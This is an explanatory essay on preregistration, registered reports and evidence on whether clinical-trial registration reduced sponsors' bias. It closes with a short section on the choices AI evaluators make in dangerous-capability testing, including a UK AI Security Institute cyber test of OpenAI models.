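Small trials of this idea look promising. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a scheme that gave two journals extra reviewers solely to compare manuscripts with their registrations. They checked 21 manuscripts, and the authors dealt with most of their comments. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that the method is workable but not how many discrepancies it prevents. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, by Jones, Adams and colleagues, describes a much larger trial at 13 journals, which tested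 just giving registry information to the ordinary reviewers. This appears to be the trial that the TARG group says failed to reduce discrepancies. Assigning someone specifically to make the comparison may matter more than supplying the registry information.

Checks before acceptance still happen only if the journal chooses to run them. *The Lancet* has an ombudsman, and people have called for independent oversight of editors for decades. Goldacre and colleagues think an outside appeals process would probably help, but they know of no evidence on whether it works. They also warn that it could be slow or open to abuse by interest groups. At a minimum, they propose that journals publish online every critical letter that meets a basic quality standard, as *The BMJ* already does. Readers could then find out what was wrong with an article, though the letters would not correct the article itself.

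## Registered reports: accepting a study before its results exist

COMPare's letters reached editors after they had accepted the articles. With a *registered report*, editors decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect data. Reviewers assess the plan, and if the editors accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

Psychologists developed the format, mostly for academic research. In 1966 Robert Rosenthal proposed that journals should judge studies on their procedures alone, and a small journal of parapsychology (the study of supposed psychic powers) accepted some studies this way until 1992. *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* launched the modern version in 2013. By June 2021, 295 journals had adopted it, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial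 evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The Center, a non-profit, promotes the format and runs a website where many researchers store their plans. In May 2026 *Nature* announced it was extending registered reports to every field it publishes.

### How the two stages work

At stage 1 the researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods, planned number of participants and planned analysis, but no results. Reviewers can recommend rejection or ask for changes. They might ask which of three depression questionnaires will decide the outcome, at which visit, and how the researchers will handle dropouts. Once the plan is good enough, the editor grants *in-principle acceptance*, a promise to publish as long as the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence.

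The researchers then usually deposit the approved plan in a repository, where it may stay private for a while, and run the study. At stage 2 they submit the full article. Reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. They can't reopen the research question or the methods, and the editor can't reject the article for a dull result or a new objection to the design. The researchers may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as such.

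At stage 1, experts review a plan that the researchers can still change, whereas registering a trial doesn't get its design reviewed. A specialist who reviewed the plan for Study 329 in 1994 could have objected to the high dose of imipramine before any adolescent took it. Unlike registration, in-principle acceptance also prevents journals from selecting papers for their positive results, so researchers have much less to gain from switching outcomes.

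Journals can also require a study to be large enough for a negative result to be informative. *Power* is the chance that a study will get a significant result if the effect is real and of a stated size. A study with 50% power misses such an effect half the time, so a negative result is weak evidence that the effect is absent. *Nature Human Behaviour* requires at least 95% power for conventional significance tests in registered reports, according to *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond* (Allen and Mehler, 2019).

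The procedure has gaps. In-principle acceptance binds the journal, but the researchers can still abandon the article if they dislike the results. A dishonest team could run the study before submitting the plan, though its data might be unusable if the reviewers asked for a different design. Readers also need to see the approved plan, but in 2018 only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required authors to make it public. In 2021, 87% of 213 journals did.

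Some journals offer a weaker version called results-blind review, in which reviewers decide whether to accept a finished study before seeing its results. This stops reviewers from favouring positive findings, but it doesn't stop researchers from choosing what to report after looking at the data.

### How often hypotheses succeed

If authors and journals prefer positive results, a format that removes this preference should produce more negative results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

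Allen and Mehler counted all clearly stated hypotheses in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine, and found that the data did not support 60.5% of them. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* incorrectly gives this figure as the share of reports, rather than hypotheses, with null results. For ordinary articles, Allen and Mehler relied on other people's estimates that 5% to 20% of findings are null, and they called the comparison exploratory. Both studies used registered reports published by the autumn of 2018, so they must share many articles and do not independently confirm each other. A later and larger comparison, O’Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles and also found fewer supported hypotheses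 in the registered reports.

None of this proves that the format caused the difference, because researchers choose whether to use it. Guaranteed publication is most useful to researchers with risky hypotheses, and those confident of a positive result have little reason to accept months of extra review. Many registered reports are also replications, perhaps of findings that somebody doubted. Replication seems to explain a small part of the difference, since Allen and Mehler found that the data failed to support 54.5% of hypotheses in new research, compared with 66% in replications.

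Riskier hypotheses may explain more of the gap, but they can't make the 96% believable. If every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, the share supported would equal the average power of the studies. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right every time and run studies with 96% power, slightly more than *Nature Human Behaviour* requires. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The results were significant in 97 of the original studies but only 36 of the repeats.

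The 44% is much easier to believe. If a share *p* of the hypotheses are true, power is 95% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the expected share of supported hypotheses is 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which equals 44% when *p* is about 43%. With 80% power, *p* would have to be 52%. Researchers who are right about half the time would therefore produce roughly the figure that Scheel and her co-authors found, without any selective reporting.

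Data from parapsychology help test whether registered reports have fewer significant results because researchers use them for riskier hypotheses. If psychic powers don't exist, no hypothesis about them is riskier than any other, and about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of the early scheme in parapsychology, found significant results in 8.4% of tests in registered reports (11 of 131) and 28.4% in other articles (66 of 232). Riskier hypotheses can't explain that difference, though more careful researchers may have chosen the format.

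The ordinary success rate also varies by field. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that results supported the stated hypothesis in only 55.5% of 1,206 articles, even though authors had preregistered just a tenth of the articles in the wider sample. A high rate of failed hypotheses is therefore not enough to show that a format is working. It has to be compared with the rate in ordinary articles from the same field.

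### Is a dated plan enough on its own?

Most psychologists who *preregister* a study file a dated plan without any review or promise of publication, so researchers can use these studies to examine how much the plan achieves by itself. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but did not find them.

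Two earlier comparisons that they describe found a lower share of positive results in preregistered studies than in studies that weren't preregistered, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other. But both counted registered reports as preregistered studies, so the registered reports may account for some or all of the gap.

We would expect this pattern if publication bias caused much of the distortion in published results. An unreviewed plan doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a null result or researchers from leaving it unpublished. The exception is *Study preregistration*, which used a registry of parapsychology studies and found support for 16 of 100 preregistered hypotheses, against 95 of 204 in papers without preregistration. However, the preregistered group consisted of studies that had posted their results, so journals' preferences may have affected it less.

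### Reviewers' ratings of quality

The Center for Open Science also tested whether registered reports are better research. Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles on 19 criteria. Half of the comparison articles came from the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched article in random order, and judged the methods before reading the results.

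Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for rigour of methods, rigour of analysis and overall quality. They were small for novelty of the question, where the uncertainty range included a slight advantage for ordinary articles. So there was no clear sign that the format makes research less original, as its critics fear.

Comparing papers by the same lead authors partly addresses the worry that more careful researchers choose registered reports, but a researcher may still save the format for an especially well-planned project. The Center also promotes registered reports, so it was like a sponsor testing its own product. Errington acknowledged that nobody had randomly assigned studies to one format or the other, and another member of the team called for a randomised trial.

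### Departures from preregistered plans

Unlike a registered report, ordinary preregistration doesn't require anyone to compare the plan with the article. Claesen and colleagues set out to make this comparison for all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the articles' 38 plans, 11 were unusable. The team could not clearly identify or find the final version of four, and the other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

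Of the 27 studies with usable plans, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors had not fully disclosed. These were the most common kinds:

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all departures | Studies with undisclosed departures |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding participants | 5 | 12 |
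| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

As in COMPare, one undeclared change was enough to count against a study. Some changes were trivial, such as testing 81 children instead of 80, which one team disclosed. The undisclosed exclusions and analyses are more worrying, because they can turn a null result into a significant one. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. They also sent authors their assessments and changed some in response.

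Larger studies found similar results. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) examined 459 preregistrations and found that 52% of the studies omitted a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% reversed or otherwise changed the direction of a prediction. It did not find enough evidence that the added or changed hypotheses were more likely to be statistically significant, so carelessness may explain many of them. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, by Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, checked 300 studies. It found that plans often lacked details and that researchers often failed to disclose departures from them, with no improvement over time. Plans written on more comprehensive templates were usually easier to follow.

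Registered reports should do better, since reviewers have to compare the finished paper with the accepted plan at stage 2. But many have described their hypotheses too vaguely for a reader to tell exactly what the researchers were testing.

### The Protzko retraction

In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by John Protzko and colleagues, not itself a registered report, on whether rigorous methods produce findings that other laboratories can repeat. Four laboratories had spent six years testing 16 new findings and repeating one another's studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working*, effects in the independent repeats averaged 97% of the size found in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The authors saw this as support for large samples, preregistration and openness. Among them were Brian Nosek,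 the Center's executive director, and Leif Nelson, whose group had helped make psychologists aware of selective reporting.

The paper stated that all the confirmatory tests, replications and analyses had been preregistered, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out that this was untrue of the analysis behind the paper's title. The project had originally set out to study the "decline effect", the idea that findings shrink as scientists keep studying them. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica (2023) went through the public files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019. Neither plan described the paper's main measure of replicability, and notebooks containing that analysis appeared about a year after the second plan.

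The measure was also generous. It counted a repeat as a success if the result was significant in the predicted direction, even if that result was inconsistent with the first one, and it included laboratories' repeats of their own studies. Readers can't tell whether the authors chose this definition because it gave a high figure. Preregistering the definition would have ruled that out.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cited, among other problems, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). The editors did not rule out a new submission.

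Others found it hard to see the problems as simple errors. Jessica (2024), whom the journal had asked to be a reviewer in the investigation, reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that earlier reviewers had told the authors the paper lacked details about the pilot studies. A commenter on that post said the journal had also known this and published the paper anyway.

A statement that a study was preregistered is worth little until someone reads the registration. In this case, the dated documents let outsiders establish what the team had planned, which nobody has managed to do for the disputed analysis plan in Study 329.

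### Lost discoveries and false assurance

Some researchers doubt that binding plans are worth the trouble. Michel Pham and Travis Oh, who study marketing, argue that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good science. The economists Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle think plans have limited value when others can repeat a study, because a few replications will correct a false finding. That argument is weaker for a large drug trial, which few people can afford to repeat.

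Allen and Mehler support registered reports but acknowledge their drawbacks. Once data collection starts, researchers can't use what they learn to improve the planned test. Allen and Mehler had spent a lot of time preparing complex analyses that they might never use, because the data failed a preliminary check. In their experience, the extra work can easily double the length of a project, which is a serious problem for a young researcher on a short contract.

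The usual reply to the worry that registered reports hinder discovery is that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. Readers can then treat an unexpected finding as a reason for a new study. This seems right, but readers tend to assume that an unlabelled analysis was planned, so an honest researcher's finding looks weaker than an identical one that a rival didn't label. In-principle acceptance removes much of this disadvantage because the journal has already agreed to publish. The format still doesn't suit research that starts without a hypothesis, and nobody seriously proposes it for all of science.

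Labelling does not resolve the worry about false assurance. All 24 studies with undisclosed departures from their plans carried a badge that could have led readers to trust them more. A study can also follow its plan perfectly and still ask a silly question or measure the wrong thing. Jessica advises researchers to preregister if it helps, but "don't expect these practices to transform your results into solid science".

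Stage 1 review addresses part of this problem because reviewers assess the question and methods as well as the plan's date. They may still not know how many versions the researchers tried before writing the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a way to close this gap for experiments in which each extra attempt costs pennies.

### Why commercial sponsors rarely need it

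The case for registered reports in medicine is strong. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. *BMC Medicine* has offered a version of the format for clinical trials since before 2022, and some supporters of the format want journals to require it for all trials. But most of the journals that adopted it in its first eight years were outside medicine.

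One obstacle is that trial investigators already need approval from an ethics committee, and often from a funder and a regulator, and Stage 1 review typically adds several months. If the reviewers ask for changes, the ethics committee may have to approve the plan again, and it may want changes of its own. Some journals and funders have tried to shorten the process by reviewing proposals together, so that successful applicants get funding and in-principle acceptance at the same time.

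In return for the delay, an academic is guaranteed publication even if the result is null. A drug company gains much less from this guarantee. If its drug works, a good journal will probably want the trial anyway, and if the drug fails, the company may prefer not to publish. Months of delay may also cost it sales while the drug is under patent, and a regulator may already have given it expert criticism of the design.

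Unlike trial registration, registered reports are usually optional. A sponsor can skip stage 1 review, wait for the results, and send a successful trial to the same journal as an ordinary article. An editor who refused to consider it would risk losing an important trial to another journal, so requiring registered reports would probably work only if the leading journals did it together, as they did with registration.

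## Whether registration has reduced sponsors' advantage

Companies rarely submit their trials as registered reports, so registration is the main public commitment they make before seeing results. The audits show that sponsors often depart from what they registered, but not whether published results would favor sponsors even more if nobody had to register. To find that out, researchers have to compare trials from before and after registration became normal, or trials registered on time with those registered late or not at all. Nobody has assigned registration at random, so either comparison also reflects other differences between the two groups of trials.

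### American heart trials before and after 2000

The most dramatic figures come from trials of heart disease treatments. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, between 1970 and 2012. All tested drugs or dietary supplements, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did.

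ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Investigators had registered all 25 later trials before publishing them, and none of the 30 earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration made outcome switching harder. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their original primary outcome. That range is close to the success rate of the earlier trials.

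The dates fit this explanation badly, though. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had funding before 2000, so their investigators can hardly have registered them before enrolling patients. Only one of those 18 showed a benefit, so the success rate had already fallen sharply among trials that began without a registry entry. The 1997 law behind the registry did not require entries to list outcomes, and 13 of the 25 trials had been published by the time the journal editors required this in 2005. Some investigators may have registered their outcomes during the trial, before they saw the results, which would also have constrained them. But Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether registration came before publication.

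Several other things changed over the same period. About half of the earlier trials used a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or artery width, as the primary outcome, while most of the later ones counted events such as heart attacks and deaths. Improving a measurement is usually easier than preventing deaths. The table sorts the trials by the primary outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, though a few could go in either row.

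| Primary outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily measurement | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |

The fall is just as steep among trials that counted illness or death, so the change in outcomes explains little of it. The choice of treatments also explains little. Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fatty acids and none showed a benefit, but excluding them still leaves only 2 successes in 17 trials. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the comparisons did not get tougher.

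Better routine care is harder to rule out. A new treatment has less room to help patients who already do well without it, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain the trend. The institute also helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause.

These trials are also poorly suited to measuring a commercial sponsor's advantage, because their main funder was a public body with no product to sell. Companies did contribute money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. If registration did cause the fall, it restrained investigators who hoped for a positive result, but that doesn't tell us how a company would respond.

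### The same drugs under different funders

Companies may pay to test better drugs, or test their drugs against weaker ones, so comparing the success rates of industry trials and other trials isn't enough to measure a sponsor's advantage. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do both. To avoid this problem, she compared trials of the same two drugs under different funders.

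Oostrom opens with trials comparing Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993, with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 were double-blind and randomised, and they used the same standard outcomes. Three trials are too few to prove anything, so she repeated the comparison across many pairs of antidepressants and antipsychotics, and combined results from 509 published trials.

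She did this with *fixed effects*, which give each drug in each pairing its own baseline. The calculation compares only trials of the same pairing, such as Effexor against Prozac. It takes the difference between Effexor's results when Wyeth was paying and when it wasn't, then averages such differences over all the pairings. A company can't produce a gap on this measure by picking a weak rival, because the rival is the same whether or not the company paid for the trial.

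In trials involving the maker of paroxetine, the drug in Study 329, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The drug's advantage over placebo was therefore 14 points larger in the trials involving its maker.

Across all the pairings, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations better when its maker was involved, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of results among the treatment groups in her data. The average drug beat its comparator by 0.35 standard deviations, so the gap is 49% of the average advantage. The gap shrinks to 0.10 standard deviations if large trials count for more than small ones, but it remains significant. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in their trial.

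Oostrom used the same outcome for every trial of a given kind, regardless of which outcome the article stressed. For antidepressants, it was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, measured as near as possible to eight weeks. If a company had reported that result only in a table and stressed a different one in its abstract, as in Study 329, her figures would not have changed. Outcome switching therefore can't explain the gap she found or any later fall in it.

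She attributes most of the gap to trials that companies did not publish. Among trials of sponsored drugs, those with better results were more likely to be published, while for other drugs there was hardly any link. Adding the 77 unpublished trials whose results she could find reduced the gap by 20%. Many more must be missing, since her data included results for only 23% of 163 comparable trials registered between 2006 and 2010. When she assumed that she had only one in four trials and that all the missing ones resembled the 77, the gap fell by about 90%. This estimate is only a rough guide because it counts each of the 77 trials 19 times.

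The design of the trials seemed to matter much less. Oostrom estimated how well each drug should have done given its dose, the trial's length and size, and the patients' age, sex, dropout rate and initial illness. These features explained about 4% of the gap. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −38% to 45%, so design could account for almost half of the gap. A negative figure would mean that sponsors' designs had worked against their own drugs. Her data also omit features that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

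#### The gap after 2005

In trials published up to 2005, the maker's involvement gave its product an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations. In later trials the advantage was about 0.07, a statistically significant fall. The advantage was 0.19 in unregistered trials and approximately zero in registered ones, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 0.39 to an increase of 0.01.

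These two pieces of evidence overlap heavily, because registered trials appeared about ten years later than unregistered ones on average. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of recent trials with old ones. Only 12% of the sample was registered. Oostrom counted a trial as registered if it had a ClinicalTrials.gov number, so the registered group may include trials that their sponsors registered late.

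Other changes after 2005 could also have narrowed the gap. Congress passed its law on posting results in 2007, and sponsors of registered trials were publishing more of them. The gap narrowed gradually, as we would expect if registration worked as it spread, but any slow improvement in research habits would produce the same pattern. Oostrom acknowledges that she can't separate these causes.

It is also unclear how registration would have reduced sponsors' advantage. If the advantage comes from hidden trials, it should disappear when their results come out. But by Oostrom's estimate, most registered antidepressant trials from 2006 to 2010 had produced no results that she could find. One plausible explanation is that sponsors became less selective about which trials they left unpublished, since a registry entry lets outsiders ask about a missing trial, but her data don't test this.

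### Results just over the line

Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of selective reporting in the trial results themselves. They took 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, all testing drugs in the middle or late stages before approval. Sponsors had registered 3,604 of the trials by their start date and 1,206 afterwards.

They first converted each p-value into a *z-score*, which measures how far a result is from "no difference" in units of its likely chance error. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, and larger scores mean smaller p-values. Honestly reported results should form a smooth curve around 1.96, because chance errors and drug effects both vary continuously and 1.96 is only a conventional cutoff. A sudden jump there, with far more trials scoring 1.97 than 1.95, suggests that someone nudged results across the cutoff or held back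 results that fell just short.

The test estimates the density of scores on each side of the line and compares the two estimates at the line. In the trials registered late, the density was about 54% higher just above the line than just below it. There was no detectable jump in the trials registered by the start date.

Two further findings fit the idea that people were managing their results. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, as we would expect if investigators improved only the result by which others would judge the trial. The jump came mainly from trials that sponsors registered after more than a tenth of the trial's duration had passed, which gave them more time to see data before naming an outcome.

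But sponsors who register on time may be more scrupulous in general. In the same data, 57% of the trials registered on time had an independent committee monitoring the data, compared with 46% of the others. In *Prospective registration was associated with a reduced risk of bias*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) also found that trials registered in advance were more likely to blind patients and staff. Registration is very unlikely to have caused the blinding, because investigators normally plan it before they register.

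Decker and Ottaviani therefore compared trials by the same sponsor, again using fixed effects. They counted results in a narrow window around the significance threshold, from z = 1.76 to z = 2.16 (p-values from about 0.08 down to 0.03). In late-registered trials, 63% of the results in this window were significant. The share was 8.6 percentage points lower in trials registered on time, and 9.9 points lower in the same-sponsor comparison. So the difference doesn't seem to exist only because honest companies register early and dishonest ones late.

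The comparison within sponsors is significant only at the 10% level, however, and it depends on the width of the window. Decker and Ottaviani chose theirs after looking at the data, the kind of choice that a preregistered plan is meant to settle. To their credit, they also report what happens with other widths:

| Window around 1.96 | Difference across all trials (percentage points) | Difference within the same sponsor (percentage points) |
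|---|---|---|
| ± 0.10 | −6.8 | −0.2 |
| ± 0.15 | −9.0 | −10.3 |
| ± 0.20 (main analysis) | −8.6 | −9.9 |
| ± 0.25 | −6.8 | −5.9 |
| ± 0.30 | −4.6 | −3.5 |

In the comparison within sponsors, the difference reaches even the 10% level only with windows of 0.15 and 0.20. There are reasons to expect a weaker result in narrower windows, which contain few trials, and in wider ones, which include many results that nobody would have needed to nudge. Even so, while the difference remains within sponsors, the evidence for it is weak.

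#### The trials that report nothing

Sponsors had posted results for only 43.5% of the roughly 50,000 trials that met the study's other criteria, and an exact p-value for a primary outcome in 9.5%. Decker and Ottaviani's counts imply that sponsors posted results for about 55% of the trials registered on time and 30% of those registered late. The posted results in the two groups have therefore been selected to different degrees. The jump in the late group may come from sponsors who altered an analysis to reach statistical significance or from sponsors who didn't post results that narrowly missed it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

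The absence of a jump at 1.96 also can't rule out selective reporting among trials registered on time. Suppose a company registers ten trials properly and posts only the five best results. If it discards bad failures and near misses alike, the curve can stay smooth at 1.96 even though the published record makes the drug look much better than it is. Switching from an outcome with a p-value of 0.30 to one with 0.001 doesn't cause a jump there either. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence against one kind of manipulation in the minority of trials that report, but weak evidence that those trials give a fair picture of their drugs.

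### Where registration seemed to change nothing

In a 2015 working paper, Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys reported no evidence that the editors' 2005 rule had affected publication bias. They registered their plan first and, according to BITSS's *Does trial registration make an impact on publication bias?*, offered $200 to whoever best guessed the result. They planned to compare p-values in medical journals from before and after the rule, looking at the share just below 0.05 and the share below 0.001. If registration had reduced selective publication, the share just below 0.05 should have fallen.

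The statistician Andrew Gelman had published their proposal on his blog, and readers spotted problems before any results were in. Commenters pointed out that dating articles only by year makes it hard to separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that changed in 2005 (Gelman, 2014). The team also studied only journals that had adopted the rule, though others could have served as a control group. Editors might also have kept preferring significant results and chosen them from registered trials. In that case, registration could have made the reporting in each article more honest without changing the mix of published p-values.

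Timing may also have hidden an effect. Oostrom found that antidepressant trials typically took four years from registration to publication. Articles from 2006 and 2007 would therefore mostly describe trials that were already running when the rule began, and whose entries did little to establish the original plan. A null result from such a design shows that the rule had no large, rapid effect on published p-values, but the design could easily have missed a slow or modest one.

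In an earlier comparison of trials of new cancer drugs, registration alone did not seem to help either. EASE's *Effect of oncology trial registration on published findings* (2010) summarises the study, in which Rasmussen, Lee and Bero compared how often published reports of registered and unregistered trials were favourable. Most registered cancer trials had not been published, so the comparison could cover only the ones that investigators had chosen to write up.

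#### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Evidence from economics suggests that what a registration contains matters more than whether it exists. Economists can register an experiment with only a few details, or attach a full analysis plan. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised experiments in 15 leading journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

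Registration alone did not detectably change the clustering of results around the 5% and 10% significance thresholds. Articles with an analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking and publication bias around the 5% threshold, probably because registration without a plan leaves researchers free to choose the analysis later.

The null finding on registration alone is weaker evidence against registration than it seems. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as preregistered if its authors had registered it before the experiment ended. Only 29 of the 314 articles would qualify if registration had to come before the start. Economists' randomised experiments also showed little p-hacking in the first place, which left little for registration to remove. The positive finding is also uncertain, because researchers who volunteer a detailed plan may be the ones least inclined to p-hack. Brodeur and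 colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory and reluctant authors wrote them to satisfy the rule.

Medical trials offer a partial test of the same idea. In 2013 experts published SPIRIT, a 33-item checklist for writing trial protocols, and leading medical journals endorsed it. In *The Unfolding SPIRIT of Science*, Guzman, Jelveh and Kogut examined 10,072 primary p-values from ClinicalTrials.gov to see whether results bunched less closely around the 5% significance threshold afterwards. In academic trials, the jump in the frequency of results at the threshold was less than half as large among trials that started after 2013 as among those that started before, although the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

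The most useful comparison involves trials that started before the protocol checklist but reported after it. These trials did not improve. They should have if scientists had simply become more honest, because investigators analyzed them in the later period. This suggests that newer trials improved because of how investigators planned them, and better protocols are an obvious candidate. The checklist itself may not have been the cause, because interest in protocols was already rising before 2013. The plans were also not always ready on time. Sponsors have had to upload protocols for trials completed since 2017, and about two thirds of those documents are dated after the trial began, though most predate the collection of the last primary data.

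Guzman and colleagues found no suspicious jump in company trials. Among p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, 62% of the academic ones lay in the half nearest 0.05, compared with 51% of the industry ones, which is about what an even spread would give. They also cite earlier work that found signs of p-hacking only among small companies. If large companies rarely push results below 0.05, registration can't do much to reduce the practice, and their advantage must come mainly from elsewhere, such as the trials they don't publish or the rival treatments they choose for comparison, which agrees with Oostrom's findings.

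### How strong the causal case is

The ideal test would assign some trials to register and leave others unregistered, but ethics committees and journals are unlikely to allow that. A natural experiment would be nearly as good. Researchers could have compared similar trials if the US government had strictly enforced its law for only some of them, but Decker and Ottaviani note that enforcement has been too weak for this. Journals adopted the editors' rule at different times, so a study could follow each journal before and after adoption, using the others as controls. Readers of Gelman's blog recommended something close to this, but none of the studies above did it.

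Without such a test, the evidence for a causal effect is only suggestive, and its strength depends on what we think registration was meant to change.

Oostrom's study is the best evidence on hidden trials, and the only one of these studies that measures a company's advantage directly. The advantage shrank after 2005. Registration very likely contributed, but how much is unknown. The study also covers only two classes of psychiatric drug, whose effects clinicians rate by judgement. Companies may be more or less able to influence results when the outcome is a death or a blood test.

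The case that registration has reduced sponsors' ability to push results past the threshold for statistical significance rests on Decker and Ottaviani. Their evidence is more than a simple correlation because longer delays in registering went with a clearer jump in results at that threshold, and the difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor. But a company might still register its most carefully run trials first, and the estimates within sponsors are uncertain.

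The evidence that registration has reduced sponsors' advantage is weakest for outcome switching, although registering a primary outcome seems designed to prevent it. Oostrom's method excludes switching, the jump test detects only switches that produce results near the significance threshold, and the heart trials began too early to show much about registration. Audits still find frequent switching. Chan and colleagues' comparison of articles with full confidential Danish protocols suggests that switching may have been even more common before registration, but it was a stricter test than most later audits applied.

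Registration has probably reduced sponsors' advantage, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much. The studies give more support to detailed plans made on time than to a registry number alone. Registration also helps researchers detect missing trials, a benefit that none of these comparisons measures. Without sponsors' registrations, Oostrom could not have estimated how many antidepressant trials were missing.

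## What an AI evaluator can change after seeing the scores

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many evaluations on their own models and report the results in a *system card*, usually at release. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A developer may have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if its model reaches a certain level of ability, known as a *capability threshold*. A developer that tests its own model is a sponsor, like a company that tests its own drug, and it makes at least as many choices before publishing a score.

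Evaluators with nothing to sell face the same choices. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for three OpenAI models that it had tasked with breaking into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of the models succeeded in every run that finished and the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had to settle a dozen questions to get this seemingly simple result.

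### Setting up the test

The evaluator has to decide which version of the model to test, because developers save many versions during training and often sell several with different settings. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that between 10 and 13 November AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking. It warns in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

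Academic researchers often leave out details of what they tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those it could access in full gave the date of testing. Only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, stated whether the reasoning was switched on.

The evaluator can also change the *prompt*, the text that instructs the model. Vaccaro cites evidence that small changes in wording or formatting can change a model's answers considerably. Evaluators usually rewrite a prompt after seeing how the model responds. This is reasonable because a model that misunderstands the instructions may fail a task it could have done. But if they stop rewriting when the score looks right, they have selected a result without meaning to.

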